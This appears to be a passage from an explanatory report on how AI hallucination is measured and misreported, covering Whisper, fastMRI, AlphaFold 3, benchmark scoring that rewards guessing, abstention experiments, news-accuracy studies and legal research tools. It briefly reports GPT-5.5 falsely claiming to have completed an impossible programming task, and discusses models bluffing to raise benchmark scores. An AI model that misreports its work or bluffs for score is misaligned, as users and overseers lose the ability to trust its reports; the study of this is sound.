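The word error rate counts these inventions as added words, but they raise it only slightly. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips of 20 words each, and a system invents 15 words in each of ten clips. Those 150 extra words, out of 20,000, raise its error rate by 0.75 percentage points. If the system also mishears 5% of words, its error rate is 5.75%, so it ranks above a system that mishears 6% but never invents anything.

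Word error rate also treats every word alike, so an added "um" counts as much as an added "killed". It does show how much correction a typical transcript needs. To find invented text, a tester could check each clip's error rate, which a long invented passage can push above 100%. This requires a correct transcript for comparison, which Whisper users don't normally have.

Koenecke and colleagues looked for possible inventions by transcribing clips twice with Whisper and finding passages that changed, then checked them by hand. They would have missed any invention that was the same both times, so the true rate may be higher. They also ran the 187 affected clips through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others, and found no comparable inventions. That comparison put Whisper at a disadvantage, because they had selected the clips for its failures. When they tested a later version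 of Whisper in December 2023, most of the clips no longer caused inventions.

### False structures in MRI scans

An MRI scanner takes many measurements, which a computer turns into an image. Taking fewer measurements shortens the scan, but the computer then has to fill in what is missing. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, eight groups submitted 19 systems that reconstructed brain images from as little as an eighth of the usual measurements. The organisers had complete data for 894 test scans, so they could compare each reconstruction with the full image.

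They ranked the systems by structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and averages the results over the image. Radiologists then judged how well the leading systems' images showed signs of disease. The same team came first in both rankings, so the average measure was useful for finding the best system.

But in their report on the results, Matthew Muckley and colleagues showed reconstructions with structures that weren't in the patient. One system created a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft and blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. A third added what looked like a fold in the surface of the brain or a prominent vessel. These are examples, so they don't show how often such errors occurred.

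A false vessel can have little effect on an average over the whole image. Suppose the vessel is 3 pixels wide and 30 long, in an image of 320 by 320 pixels. If the measure uses patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the vessel affects about 324 of roughly 100,000 patches. Even if similarity in those patches dropped from 0.95 to 0.20, the score for the image would fall by only about 0.002. Slight blurring everywhere could lower the score much more, although a radiologist would probably find it less misleading.

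### AlphaFold 3 and disordered proteins

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Many proteins have disordered parts, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2, which isn't a generative model, usually drew these parts as long, loose ribbons. A biologist can easily see from a ribbon that the program hasn't found a folded structure, even though the ribbon isn't the part's real shape.

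AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, a generative method that starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into a plausible arrangement. In their 2024 paper, Josh Abramson and colleagues reported that it was more accurate than an earlier version of AlphaFold at predicting how proteins fit together, particularly antibodies and their targets. But they found that diffusion tended to invent compact, realistic-looking structure in disordered regions.

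The usual measures of accuracy miss this almost entirely. They compare the predicted positions of atoms with positions determined by experiment, and a region that keeps moving generally has no experimentally determined positions. The score therefore leaves out that region's atoms, wherever the program places them.

Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the training data. They added structures predicted by the earlier, non-generative version, in which disordered regions appear as loose ribbons, so that AlphaFold 3 would learn to draw them the same way. They then tested the model on proteins with known disordered regions, which a test of average accuracy wouldn't have covered, and found far less invented structure. AlphaFold 3 also favours less tightly packed structures when it ranks its candidates.

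The remaining fabricated regions usually have very low confidence scores, so the model's confidence is a good guide to fabrication here. A biologist who checks the scores can disregard these regions, but software that reads only atom positions will treat them like any other part of the protein.

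## Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Language models often give answers that they would rate as doubtful if asked. Post-training could teach them to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers test models discourages this. Most tests score only accuracy, so a model gets the same score for abstaining as for answering wrongly, while a guess has some chance of being right.

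### Why abstaining never pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess a date and have a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If it guesses on 10,000 such questions, it will get about 27 right and 9,973 wrong, and it will still rank above a model that answers "I don't know" to all of them.

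Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a model might have about the answer. Abstaining scores zero whatever the right answer turns out to be. If the list of plausible answers is finite and includes a correct one, at least one answer on it must have a probability above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. (If no answer on the list were correct, guessing would score zero too, and abstaining would still gain nothing.)

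The proof also covers models that can search the web, since they have to guess or abstain whenever the search finds nothing useful. In OpenAI's post about the research, Kalai and colleagues argue that better models won't eliminate hallucination by reaching 100% accuracy, because some real questions are unanswerable.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

A test can change the incentive by subtracting *L* points for each wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

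*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold, *t*. Answering only when confidence exceeds this threshold is Chow's reject rule expressed in different units. A penalty of one point for a wrong answer gives a threshold of 50%, three points give 75% and nine points give 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

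A test can create the same incentive by giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this into a system that penalizes wrong answers, so giving 0.75 points for an abstention is equivalent to deducting three points for a wrong answer.

Exams for people have long used such penalties. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, among others. Before 2016, the SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, according to *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. That puts the threshold at 20%, the chance of guessing right among five options. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance of guessing right, so they should have guessed.

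With no penalty for wrong answers, the hypothetical System A leads System B by ten points, with 60 questions right to System B's 50. System A attempts 36 more questions than System B and gets ten more right and 26 more wrong, so its extra attempts succeed about 28% of the time. A threshold of 28% corresponds to a penalty of about 0.38, which is why the ranking changes at that penalty.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

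Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, show the same reversal on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's post compares the two, referring to GPT-5-mini as gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues later retested both, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

| Model and conditions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
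|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI's post | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's post | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, later run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, later run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini in both runs, although it gave roughly three to four times as many wrong answers. In the later run, a penalty of about a twelfth of a point per wrong answer would have been enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

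When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Its lower accuracy without that instruction therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge. It also abstained mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. Without the instruction, 43% of its attempts were right. The instruction added about 62 attempts per 100 questions, but only about 9% of these added to its correct answers.

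If each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions on the plain questions and o4-mini about −56. Both would do worse than a model that never answered, which would score 0.

### Ten popular benchmarks

Most other tests that a developer could use to choose models create the same incentive as SimpleQA. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know": GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. In SWE-bench, for example, a model has to fix a problem in real software. A model that reports that it can't find a fix gets the same score as one that submits a fix that doesn't work.

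The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations and a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the result doesn't show what share of all tests reward guessing. HELM, the large collection behind one of the leaderboards, includes some tests that accept "I don't know", but they aren't on its main leaderboard. Several of the ten benchmarks also use a language model as the judge. These judges sometimes accept long but wrong solutions to mathematical problems, which further rewards bluffing.

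### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested how scoring affects whether a developer would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They chose a simple consistency check, in which a model answers a question twice and then checks whether its two answers agree. The system returns the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

They ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check. Under the ordinary, or closed, rubric, the prompt contained only the question. Under the open rubric, it also stated how much an abstention would earn, at thresholds equivalent to penalties of zero, one, three and nine points. The table shows average scores per question, first without the check and then with it.

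| Model | Ordinary, no penalty | Ordinary, one-point penalty | Open, no penalty | Open, one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

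The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Its share of wrong answers (accuracy minus the one-point-penalty score) fell from 44% to 14%, so the check removed about four wrong answers for every right one it lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check.

A fairly small penalty for errors would change that decision. Based on the rounded figures, the check raises the overall score once the penalty per error exceeds about a quarter of a point for GPT-5, or about half a point for Gemini 3 Pro.

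Under the open rubric, the check improved every model's score, both with and without a penalty for wrong answers. The gain without a penalty was only one or two points per 100 questions, and it came from a changed procedure. Because abstaining earned nothing in that condition, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The system could make that switch only because the prompt stated the scoring rule. The main advantage of an open rubric is that it lets one system guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't.

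Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a one-point penalty, Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 changed most when prompted to guess, with its accuracy rising from 0.37 to 0.46, so it could answer more questions than its ordinary score indicated.

The experiment doesn't reliably show which of the four models is best, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't adjust for cost. The check also takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model three times for each question.

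### When saying nothing gets the best score

At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

This result makes sense, even though such a program is useless, if a wrong answer really does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. People are then better off without a system that is wrong more than one time in ten. System B, which is wrong in a sixth of its attempts, would score −40 at that penalty, and a hospital should probably not use it to look up drug doses without checking its answers.

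A score of zero doesn't show whether a model knows nothing or is merely too cautious. Kalai and colleagues recommend testing models with several penalties for wrong answers, including a penalty of zero. On the test without a penalty, a model that always abstained would score zero and would also be ignoring an instruction to guess. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 on that test.

### Whether models follow the stated rule

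An open rubric is useful only if models can follow it. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but other researchers have had less success getting models to do this.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points on three tests of mathematics, science and expert knowledge. The ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, hardly ever abstained more as the penalty grew. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

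Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least ten points, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models improved, which supports the claim that models' stated confidence contains useful information about their errors that they don't use when deciding whether to answer. But all ten scores remained below zero because the stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of 0.50.

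More abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. Some prompts stated the rule in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used. Others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 factual questions:

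| Prompt | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the three thresholds got stricter. Instead, the abstention rate stayed flat or fell slightly. At the 75% threshold, one extra line about the format of the reply raised the rate from 20% to 91%. For about 40% of the questions, one version of a model declined to answer at some threshold but answered at a stricter one.

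Moon acknowledges a more charitable explanation for the flat rate of about 92%. The models may have thought almost all their answers had less than a 50% chance of being right, which would lead them to abstain at all three thresholds. If so, they were far too pessimistic. When Moon applied the 50% threshold from outside, using recalibrated estimates of whether each answer was true, the models answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

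When Moon calibrated the outside threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another about less popular subjects, it did worse at the 75% threshold than always abstaining. So anyone who uses this method needs labelled questions that resemble the ones people will ask.

It isn't clear why the four models in the SimpleQA experiment responded to the threshold when the others didn't. Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that stated penalties instead of abstention credits, so the wording probably isn't the whole explanation. Moon's models were much smaller, and Wang and colleagues used harder problems with more reasoning. No one has yet varied the model and the type of question separately.

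### Penalties in training

If incentives cause guessing, changing them during training should reduce it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025). They first confirmed that prompts alone did little. Across 11 leading models, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of answers were wrong, even when the prompts stated penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers.

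They then trained small models with reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to earn more reward. The usual reward is one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Mohamadi and colleagues kept the point for a correct answer, gave zero for "I don't know" and subtracted a penalty for errors. On difficult problems from the MATH benchmark, they got these results:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
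|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A one-point penalty nearly halved the wrong answers and removed only about one right answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty to ten points removed another 3.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 25 right ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

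A model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles partway through training. It then recovered and abstained on only about 10% of them, while still declining nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded in the right direction, but only weakly. Moon had similar trouble training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated thresholds. The model learned to abstain on 99% of questions at the 75% threshold, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made it answer more than 93% of them.

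These experiments are good evidence that rewards during training affect guessing, but they don't test whether public leaderboards do. Kalai and colleagues argue that they do, because developers in effect optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment in which changing a leaderboard changed the models.

### Other causes, and hallucination rates that fell anyway

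The LessWrong post raises two objections to treating incentives as the main cause. It discusses only the preprint's abstract and introduction, and its author acknowledges that the rest of the preprint may answer the objections.

One objection is that the people and models that grade answers during post-training make mistakes. If a grader can't tell that a plausible answer is false, training will reinforce that answer over "I don't know", even if the scoring rule penalises errors. A model could therefore learn to give answers that it is able to recognise as wrong. Kalai and colleagues mention graders that accept bad answers, but their proof assumes that the grader is always right.

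The post also discusses why leading models now hallucinate less, even though their benchmark scores have kept rising. When its author tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both declined to give Adam Kalai's birthday, for which DeepSeek-V3 had given three false dates. A newer DeepSeek model still invented dates, but abstained when the prompt offered that option, much as Moon's models did.

Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination has declined substantially. They describe accuracy scores as a barrier to adopting remedies, but some developers may still adopt them. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA. The evidence therefore better fits the weaker claim that accuracy scores slow progress against hallucination than the claim that they explain why it persists.

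The LessWrong author also wonders whether developers could train a model to guess only on multiple-choice tests. An open rubric would have a similar effect, but the model could read the rule instead of having to recognise that it was taking a test.

### Questions that come without a penalty

People who use a chatbot rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that prompts that leave this out are therefore more realistic, and that a test with hidden but appropriate penalties could measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself. A model that follows a stated scoring rule perfectly may still guess when someone asks about a medicine without giving a confidence threshold.

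Setting a penalty for wrong answers is difficult because the same mistake can be trivial or dangerous. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) notes that a wrong birthday usually does no harm but could matter greatly if a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models avoid this problem by only ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, an order consistent with any penalty above zero.

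Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out much of what a careful person would say. "I would guess 1932" falls between a flat answer and an abstention, and a response can also omit a doubtful detail or ask what the question means. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories deliberately simple and would like tests to handle hedged answers as well.

### What test makers have changed

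Some test makers now penalise false answers in their main results. Artificial Analysis ranks models on AA-Omniscience first by net score and reports accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Anthropic also used a net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Net score deducts one point for every false answer, so a model that is 60% sure scores better on average by answering, whether the question is about an obscure acronym or the safe load of a lift.

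Artificial Analysis' overall index still uses accuracy and the hallucination rate instead of net score, so a system can lose points by answering more questions correctly. If System A correctly answered the four questions it had declined to answer, the points it earns towards the index would fall from 6.5 to 6.4, although its net score would rise from 24 to 28.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis developed with the legal AI company Harvey, has a stricter rule for longer work. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. The benchmark tests AI agents on 120 private legal tasks from 24 practice areas. A panel of three judges grades the work, and the evaluation checks each piece against the task's source documents.

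This means that an invention loses more credit when the rest of the work is better. If a memo already meets every requirement, adding a citation with a 10% chance of being a material hallucination risks all of its credit for no gain. But an agent that hasn't earned any credit still loses nothing by guessing.

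## How public debate confuses the two

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience publish each model's accuracy and hallucination rate and define both measures. People who repeat the numbers often leave out the definitions, so a correct number can end up in a false statement. This also happens in advertisements and legal disputes.

### Gemini 3 Pro's 142%

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 88%. In *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, the newsletter The Batch described the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the two percentages would be shares of the same questions and could not add up to more than 100%, but they add up to 142%.

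The 88% covers only responses that weren't fully correct, which were 46% of the total. Gemini therefore answered about 40% of all questions wrong and 54% right. The newsletter also reported its net score of 13, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. That score implies nearly the same figure, with 41% wrong.

Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong on about 33% of the questions, and it abstained or was partly right on about 24%. The newsletter's figures for it were 43% and 58%. These add up to 101%, which looks like a rounding error, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude answered every question and got more than half of them wrong.

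The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave a better explanation: a high rate on this test indicates overconfidence, not ignorance. A few months later, The Batch's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* also defined the rate correctly.

### GPT-5.5's wrong answers

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and reported 1.51 false answers for every correct one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right, so the model gave false answers to about 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 for every correct answer.

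The article made the same calculation for two other models. The corrected figures below use the net scores and hallucination rates in *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers per right answer | Ratio in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 46% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 55% | 22% | 0.40 | 0.88 |

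GPT-5.5 still does worst, but its ratio is about 1.5 times Claude's, where the article has 2.4 times. Gemini also moves slightly ahead of Claude. (The article gave Claude and Gemini an accuracy of about 57%, which seems to be their score on Artificial Analysis' overall index.)

Live in the Future wrote that it couldn't check how Artificial Analysis defines hallucination because the full methodology is proprietary, but the formula is on Artificial Analysis' public page for the test. The article concedes that few people ask questions as obscure as the test's in their daily work, so GPT-5.5 wouldn't hallucinate 86% of the time when summarizing or translating.

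The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's 57% accuracy and 86% hallucination rate without the denominator. It concluded that the model looked more like a step backward in knowing when to admit uncertainty. Yet its predecessor, GPT-5.4, had a higher hallucination rate of 89%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. The Decoder also mentioned a 14-point improvement over GPT-5.4. If that refers to the net score, GPT-5.4 got about 50% of the questions right and 44% wrong, so GPT-5.5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

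Both The Decoder and The Batch also reported other failings alongside the hallucination rate. The Decoder included a test that uses nonsensical questions, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in computer code will affect customer retention. The Batch included a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples. Falsely reporting that work is finished is a different problem from getting a date wrong, and a fix for one may not help with the other.

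### Two tests that became one

The AI Index reported in its list of highlights that hallucination rates "in a new accuracy benchmark" ranged from 22% to 94% across 26 models. In the next sentence, it reported that accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% for GPT-4o and from over 90% to 14.4% for DeepSeek R1. A reader would naturally assume that all these numbers came from one test.

The hallucination rates and the falls in accuracy come from different tests. The hallucination rates are from AA-Omniscience, and the falls in accuracy are from KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions about the difference between knowing something and believing it. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on tasks about true beliefs and 64.4% when the user expressed a false belief in the first person. A model can fail such a question without inventing anything, for example by correcting the user's belief when asked whether the user holds it.

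Stanford HAI separated the two tests later in the same chapter, but many people read only the highlights. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from the United Nations University, attributed both the hallucination rates and the falls in accuracy to a single benchmark on knowledge and belief. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* also conflated the figures.

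The chapter never explains what the hallucination rate is a percentage of. Based on the lowest rate, 22%, MyBusinessFuture's *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) says that even the best model gives a wrong answer in about one in five responses. That rate is for a version of Grok 4.20, and it is the share of wrong answers among the responses that weren't fully correct. If Grok got half of the questions right, it gave wrong answers to only 11% of all questions.

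The AI Index adds that a lower hallucination rate implies that a model has more knowledge or is better at detecting its own uncertainty. A lower rate supports only the second inference. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the second-lowest rate in the Index's chart, even though it answered few questions correctly.

Reading this kind of rate as a share of all questions makes a model look worse than it is, unless it got nothing right. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model hallucinated 4.2% of the time and answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, it answered at most 2.3% of the questions incorrectly, little more than half the 4.2% rate. Voss may also have named the wrong model, because Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon.

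### PersonQA and everyday use

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, along with their results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. According to TechSpot, o3 hallucinated in 33% of cases and o4-mini in 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini.

The comparison was fair, since all four models took the same test, and it was newsworthy because earlier generations had generally improved. But many reports treated the rates as a description of ordinary use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling* moved directly from these results to concerns about reliability in real-world applications. OpenAI describes PersonQA as "an evaluation that aims to elicit hallucinations" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which is quite different from asking ChatGPT to rewrite an email or explain a recipe.

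A widely repeated range of hallucination rates, 33% to 79%, has a similar problem. It appears in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Sources* (2025), a digest of a New York Times story. The top figure is o4-mini's result on SimpleQA. SimpleQA's developers kept questions that had already caused GPT-4 to make mistakes, so the figure will be higher than the rate in ordinary use.

The coverage also tended to leave out accuracy. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the models, reported accuracy on PersonQA of 59% for o3, 47% for o1 and 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims as well as more false ones. If accuracy and the hallucination rate are both shares of all questions, o1 left about 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 about 8%. The net score, accuracy minus the hallucination rate, would then be 31 for o1 and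 26 for o3, a much smaller difference than the doubled hallucination rate suggests. For o4-mini, it would be −12.

The results also entered a database of harms. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. Its entry *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) explains the label for each article. In one explanation, the story is classed as an incident on the grounds that misinformation had directly harmed users. In another, for a Korean newspaper's article on the same models, it is classed as a warning about possible harm because no actual harm was found. The second is right, because a developer running a test before release hasn't misinformed anyone.

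### 45% of answers about the news

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union reported in a press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that 45% of the answers misrepresented the news. Gizmodo shortened this further to the headline *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds*.

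The full report, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 2,709 answers to a common set of questions. Journalists rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing, and whether it separated opinion from fact. The 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem on at least one of these criteria. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. These three figures add up to more than 45% because an answer could have several problems.

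An answer can fail on sourcing even if everything in it is true, for instance if it gives no sources or links to a page that doesn't support the claim. So the share of answers that "got the news wrong" in the ordinary sense is closer to 20%. That 20% includes out-of-date answers as well as hallucinations. When ChatGPT was asked in May 2025 who the Pope was, it named Francis, who had died in April. That answer had been correct a few weeks earlier, so ChatGPT hadn't made it up.

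The report's closest measure of fabrication is the accuracy of direct quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, about 126 (12%) had significant problems with them, such as altered wording or attribution to the wrong person. That is just under 5% of all 2,709 answers. In one answer about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity altered a union leader's words and seems to have made up two more quotations. These figures don't cover other inventions, such as false dates, so the report doesn't contain an overall hallucination rate.

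The combined figure also distorts the comparison between assistants. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. But all four had significant accuracy problems in only 18% to 22% of answers. Most of the gap came from sourcing, where Gemini had significant problems in 72% of answers. Someone who wanted links to check would have had good reason to avoid Gemini, even though it was about as accurate as the others.

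Some outlets kept the measures apart. DW, a German broadcaster that took part in the study, reported the 45%, 31% and 20% figures separately. But Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, wrote that 45% of the answers had accuracy issues and that 20% were completely unreliable. The study found accuracy issues in 20% of the answers and had no category for completely unreliable ones.

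Voronoi, a site for data graphics, set the broadcasters' 45% beside hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience and described those rates as what users encounter in real-world deployments. The two tests differ too much for either result to help interpret the other. The broadcasters asked consumer products news questions and told the products to use particular news sources, while Artificial Analysis tests models without web search on questions it selects for difficulty.

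Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a similar project in 2026. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff rate chatbots' answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Factuality includes making accurate claims and representing the evidence correctly, as well as avoiding hallucination. Several models gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Such an answer is misleading, but the rule exists, so a low factuality score wouldn't show that a chatbot invents things.

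### Invented citations in court

Lawyers have been citing nonexistent cases from chatbots in court filings since at least 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was. He was using the model as a classifier to check its own output, and it made both kinds of error, first inventing the case and then misclassifying it as real.

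By June 2026, a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, according to Voss. In one, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight false quotations. The tracker documents real harm, but the eightfold rise doesn't show that models now invent citations eight times as often.

The count also depends on how many people use AI to write court documents, how many of them check the result, and how often a judge or an opponent notices an invented case. If ten times as many people used AI and each document were half as likely to contain an invented case, the count would still rise fivefold. It could also rise because judges had learned what to look for.

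Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people wrote with AI, which nobody records. In a November 2026 study listed in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, Javokhir Arifov and colleagues try to estimate the use of AI in state courts with detectors calibrated on documented hallucination cases. The title says that proving it "is another matter". A detector that wrongly flagged only 1% of documents written by people would produce 10,000 false alarms for every million such documents.

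### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Companies that sell legal research software responded to such cases by promising safer tools. LexisNexis advertised that the linked legal citations in its Lexis+ AI tool were 100% hallucination-free. Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested this kind of claim in 2024 with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

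Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, also hallucinated on 17%, but it gave accurate and properly supported answers to only about a fifth of the questions, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Most of its other responses were incomplete, often because it declined to answer. A lawyer who compared only hallucination rates would have thought Ask Practical Law AI as good as Lexis+ AI.

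LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that its linked citations would lead to real documents, not that its answers would be perfect. On that reading, its claim and the 17% can both be true, because a link can lead to a real judgment that doesn't support the sentence before it. But a lawyer who saw "hallucination-free" in an advertisement might reasonably have expected more. A nonexistent case is easier to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing, whereas a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the point.

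Thomson Reuters first objected that the Stanford researchers had tested Practical Law, which it considered the wrong tool for many of the questions. It then gave them access to Westlaw, which did worse. The company answered that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask. The Stanford questions included some with false premises and some meant to be difficult, so Westlaw may well do better in ordinary use. Outsiders would need to see the company's questions and grading rules to tell how much of the difference comes from easier questions and how much from more lenient grading.

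### Pieces Technologies and Workado

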